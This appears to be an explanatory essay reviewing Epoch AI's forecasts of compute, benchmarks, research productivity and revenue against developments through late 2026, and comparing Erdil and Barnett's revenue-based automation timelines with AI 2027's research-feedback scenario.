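Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how willing lenders are to finance AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and investors lent almost the whole amount. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. So lenders will finance a young AI company on this scale, at least while an established supplier takes on some of the risk.

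A harder limit on compute growth may come later in the decade. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry, and quadrupling each year would mean more than doubling capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Josh You, who made the calculation for Epoch, thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Epoch's 2025 report mentions the room for single training runs to grow but doesn't extend the calculation this far.

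The last worry was that companies would use their chips to serve customers (inference) instead of training new models. Epoch argued that the two should grow together, because a better-trained model needs less compute to give an equally good answer. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training allows ten times less inference, the company can get the same results with 10 units of each, which reduces its total from 101 units to 20.

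OpenAI's figures fit this fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, whereas research and training had the larger share in 2024. But its total capacity more than quadrupled, from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Compute for research and training would therefore have more than doubled even if it had taken up all of OpenAI's capacity in 2024.

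Pressure on the supply of chips has since grown. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Of Epoch's answers, this is the one that evidence as of late 2026 challenges most.

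### What AI would be able to do

Epoch's forecasts for software relied on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs, usually small ones affecting one or two files, in open-source programs. The best models solved about 70% of them in 2025, and Epoch expected them to solve nearly all in 2026. RE-Bench contains research engineering problems that take a person about eight hours, and Epoch expected AI to master those in 2027.

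Epoch now compares models on software with an index that combines several benchmarks. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The index has no maximum score, so it can't show whether SWE-bench is solved. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two unpublished research papers, which is much harder than repairing a file or two. The SWE-bench forecast looks about right as a forecast of ability, but the one for RE-Bench may prove too cautious, because Claude Opus 5.5 already gets more from each hour of experiments than the best human expert in Jaffe and Sherburn's test.

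Solving benchmarks hasn't made AI a substitute for an employee. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In the 2025 report, Epoch had expected AI to solve benchmarks before fully mastering the skills behind them, and was unsure how much human supervision open-ended work would still need.

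FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI thought AI might solve it as early as 2027. Epoch reported that the record in November 2025 was 38% on the three easier levels and 19% on the hardest. It also called it plausible, though unclear, that AI would prove substantial mathematical results on its own before 2030.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous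 open problem in mathematics.

Epoch had given proving a new theorem as an example of a task on which AI showed too little progress to extrapolate. Epoch was right that its method couldn't predict when AI would do this, but a reader who inferred from the lack of a trend that the ability was far off would have been badly wrong. Abilities that haven't yet appeared on any benchmark can arrive sooner than those that follow a clear trend.

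Epoch predicted that AI would raise productivity in desk-based research by at least 10–20%. It based this figure on trials with programmers who used an early coding assistant. This was a cautious reading of mixed evidence. Six of seven studies had found gains of 20–70%, but the seventh, perhaps the most rigorous, found that AI slowed programmers down by about 20%.

Researchers have since adopted AI quickly. The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge using it rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. In biology, 17% of new papers acknowledge using a language model. But these figures measure use, which can rise without researchers getting more done. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a speedup well above 20%, but the estimate covers one company whose staff know AI unusually well.

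Epoch expected few, if any, of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. A new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval, so most drugs reaching patients in 2030 were already in trials when Epoch wrote. Better AI can speed up the search for new drugs, but they would not reach patients much sooner. This is probably the safest forecast in the report, and it is too early to test.

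### How progress could outrun the projections

Most of the forecasts that have missed so far were too low. Epoch had described one way this could happen. Its projections assume that better algorithms and more compute are complements, so neither can achieve much without the other, and that companies automate AI research at the same time as other work. If AI research were automated first and its returns were high enough, the feedback loop in AI 2027 could begin. Epoch called this "difficult to rule out".

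AI could have produced the early proofs without much help from automated research, because reasoning models had already raised the pace of progress a year before Epoch published its report, and compute has kept growing at least as fast as expected. The proofs therefore don't show that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's findings at Anthropic are more direct evidence that it is. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the findings come from the situation Epoch had assumed, in which algorithms and hardware advance together.

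## Revenue, broad automation and the disagreement over timelines

Epoch's projections of compute and benchmark scores don't give a date by which AI could do most people's jobs. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, tried to estimate one from revenue. His median was about 20 years until AI can do all work that people can do remotely. Most people would find that fast, but it was slow by the standards of the AI field and many of his colleagues at Epoch.

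### Erdil's two routes to twenty years

No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil looked at what customers pay for AI. He assumed AI able to replace every remote worker would earn roughly what those workers earn. American jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

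He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach $20 trillion. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts and sells to both AI companies and large technology firms. Customers spent about $100 billion on its chips in 2024, so revenue would have to double between seven and eight times. At the recent pace of roughly one doubling a year, that would take seven to eight years.

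Erdil thought growth would slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but 25 years later it was still below $10 trillion. Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, which he considered too pessimistic. He settled on a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

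He acknowledged that the exact figure affects the date, but wrote that any allowance for a slowdown would still put full automation decades away. A mild slowdown wouldn't. Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and that the first doubling takes a year:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to double seven times |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
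| 50% (a straight line) | 127 |

The $20 trillion target is also questionable. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, $2 trillion would be enough, and revenue would reach that level more than three doublings sooner.

Erdil answers that AI won't be cheap at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks evolution made easy for people are the hardest for machines. Erdil therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces.

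The second way to arrive at 20 years is to compare AI's computing power with that of human brains. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations 20 years from now. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ a second. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform just under 10²⁵. AI would therefore have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined.

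The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and the tenfold margin is generous, since most people don't do remote work. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, the margin accounts for nearly nine of the 20 years.

Erdil put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at 30%. He put the chance at about 10% that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He called his arguments against such an acceleration "not very strong", because nobody had settled how hard a researcher's job is to automate or how much a shortage of compute would slow research.

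### Ordinary work or research

Erdil expects AI to make the economy grow explosively at some point, by doing ordinary work rather than research. He and Barnett argued this in a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and about half of that came from giving workers more capital, such as machinery. In official statistics, private research and development accounts for 0.2 percentage points, and Erdil and Barnett added roughly the same for public research. Research therefore explains about 0.4 points, or 20% of the growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

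Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and a company that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit. So a business selling AI workers has more to gain from automating ordinary jobs than from automating research. Erdil and Barnett responded to the objection that statistics understate the value of research because its benefits spread widely. They argued that even if research caused all the productivity growth that capital and labour don't explain, a 1% rise in research spending would add only half as much to output as a 1% rise in labour.

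Their other argument is that research is hard to automate. They went through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do six by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important. The tasks that need more than abstract reasoning include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argued that an AI that could do all that could already do a great many routine jobs.

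Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, though, since AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. Critics of the essay gave further reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even if the first AI workers are expensive to run. Research tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, because a team can throw away many bad ideas to find one good one. No regulator requires a human to do the work, and AI companies know this job better than any other. Once they had automated it, they could use the artificial researchers to automate everything else.

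These replies don't refute the 20% figure, but they limit what it can prove. The figure is evidence about where most of AI's economic value will come from, while the feedback loop in AI 2027 requires AI to master only one occupation. Ordinary work could be worth far more in total and still be automated later. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the case for broad automation credible but concentrates on research because AI companies say that is what they are aiming for.

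In Epoch's GATE model, an economic simulation from 2025, spending on chips and software lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, some of which pays for more chips. The model calculates how much a far-sighted society would invest, given that building too quickly raises costs. With full automation in prospect, that amount is far more than companies were spending in 2025. A slowdown like the one Erdil expects therefore depends partly on what investors believe. If they become convinced that broad automation is coming, they could bring it forward by investing more.

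### Where they part from AI 2027

| Question | AI 2027's authors | Erdil and Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Which trend matters most? | AI's growing skill at coding and research | Revenue, as a sign of useful work |
| What does AI automate first? | AI research, during 2027 | Many ordinary jobs, before AI can fully take over research |
| What makes progress accelerate? | Superhuman researchers improving software | More chips, data and capital, paid for by a largely automated economy |
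| How capable are the first AI workers? | Tens of thousands of top coders' worth, at thirty times human speed | Not much faster than people, and at least as hungry for computing power |
| What would the public notice? | The decisive steps happen inside one company within about nine months | Waves of job losses, well before growth takes off |

Erdil and Barnett describe the change they expect as "diffuse and salient", meaning it would reach most of the economy and everyone would notice it. They infer that public opinion about AI will shift sharply before the most dramatic effects arrive, so governments shouldn't assume today's attitudes will last.

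Despite their different timelines, both sides think AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work. They also agree that compute limits research, though they disagree about how much. Erdil and Barnett even think automation could make the economy grow ten times faster than it does now.

### The range of views inside Epoch

People who believe in broad automation can disagree with Erdil about when it will happen. In a 2025 Epoch podcast, Erdil and Barnett compared their median estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett thought these were roughly the longest and shortest timelines at Epoch. His timeline was still longer than that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, by about the same factor as Erdil's was longer than his.

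The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. Barnett's median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce such growth. Erdil's median for AI that could do any job remotely was 30 years, but his essay gave 20 years for what sounds like nearly the same milestone. The medians are evidently imprecise, so a difference of five or ten years between two of them may not mean much.

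Erdil was cautious mainly because AI had improved much faster at mathematics than at carrying out plans. Claude had recently taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had presumably read many guides to the game. By late 2026 this reason for caution was weaker, since agents could do the engineering for whole research projects, but the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

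Revenue had shifted Erdil's views more than any other evidence. In November 2023 he had guessed that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By the time of the podcast, he no longer found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 implausible.

### What happened to revenue

*AI in 2030* noted that AI companies' revenue had been tripling each year and projected that it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that growth continued. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) combined the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which removes the effect of one company taking customers from the other.

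| Date | OpenAI and Anthropic combined | If revenue had tripled each year from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | $39 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $131 billion | $49 billion |

The last row combines two later reports. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026).

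Quarterly results support the run rates, which can overstate revenue because a company can choose a good month and multiply it by twelve. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Their combined revenue comes to $108 billion a year, close to the August figure. This total is inexact because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

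Revenue also beat the companies' own expectations. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI had budgeted for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold or less. Anthropic's run rate had grown ninefold from the start of the year to the end of October, and OpenAI's had grown about 2.4-fold by the end of November.

Even so, there are signs of a slowdown. The combined figure rose by a quarter between August and the end of October, a pace of about 2.4 times a year, which would be slower than in either of the previous two years. But three months is a short period, and Anthropic added $10 billion in October alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

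Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, and its growth has sped up where he expected it to slow. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, whereas its sales of AI chips had previously been growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. If its revenue doubles every year, Nvidia will reach $20 trillion in annual revenue in early 2032, about the same date as in Erdil's simple extrapolation. If the growth rate instead falls by 30% with each doubling from now on, it will get there around 2040.

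### Revenue per chip

Another of Erdil's arguments can be tested against revenue data. In early 2025 he divided the AI industry's annual revenue by the world's stock of AI chips and got about $10,000 per H100-equivalent, close to the world's average economic output per person. The figure had barely changed since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had improved enormously. Revenue had grown because companies were running more chips, and he saw no reason for revenue per chip to rise much before AI had automated the economy.

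Epoch hasn't published an update of that figure. The rough update below divides each run rate by Epoch's estimate of the company's computing capacity at about the same date. It covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't strictly comparable with Erdil's worldwide number.

| Company and date | Run rate | H100-equivalents | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | $5.5 billion | 0.4 million | $14,000 |
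| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $21 billion | 1.7 million | $12,000 |
| Both companies, end of 2025 | $30 billion | At least 2.7 million | At most $11,000 |
| Both companies, end of October 2026 | $131 billion | 8.6 million, if compute grew at a fourfold yearly rate | $15,000 |

OpenAI's revenue per chip fell slightly in 2025, as Erdil had thought possible. The rise in 2026 is modest and depends on a guess about compute, which Epoch expected to grow roughly fourfold. The chip counts also leave out the machines that cloud companies use to serve the two firms' models. Including them would lower revenue per chip, perhaps by a fifth.

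Erdil looks largely right on this point. Revenue rose about 20-fold in under two years, and most of the increase came with more computing power. Anthropic seems to expect that to continue. According to EconoTimes, its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at October's rate.

### What revenue can say about timelines

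Fast growth shows that customers find AI much more useful than they did a year ago, but it is weaker evidence of how long the growth will last. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a threshold in late 2025, which would make 2026 a single spurt like the one after ChatGPT's launch. Some of the growth comes from better models and some from more people adopting existing models, and only growth from better models can continue for long. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI's revenue kept tripling, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but it implies that either growth will slow within six years or AI will transform the economy.

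For now the two companies earn less than 1% of Erdil's $20 trillion. We also can't tell from revenue whether AI will automate research or ordinary work first. Coding agents earn money by doing ordinary paid work, as Erdil and Barnett expected. But programming is the ordinary job closest to AI research, and METR thinks help from AI explains most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress.

Erdil has also moved his forecasts earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, whereas his essay had implied about 2045 for remote work alone. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. The 10% in his essay was for a more narrowly defined event over a whole decade, so the two numbers aren't directly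 comparable, but he clearly takes an early explosion more seriously than he did before.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, lengthened its timelines in late 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. It has also proposed a model relating AI revenue to the automation of coding and research, so it now uses the kind of evidence Erdil preferred.
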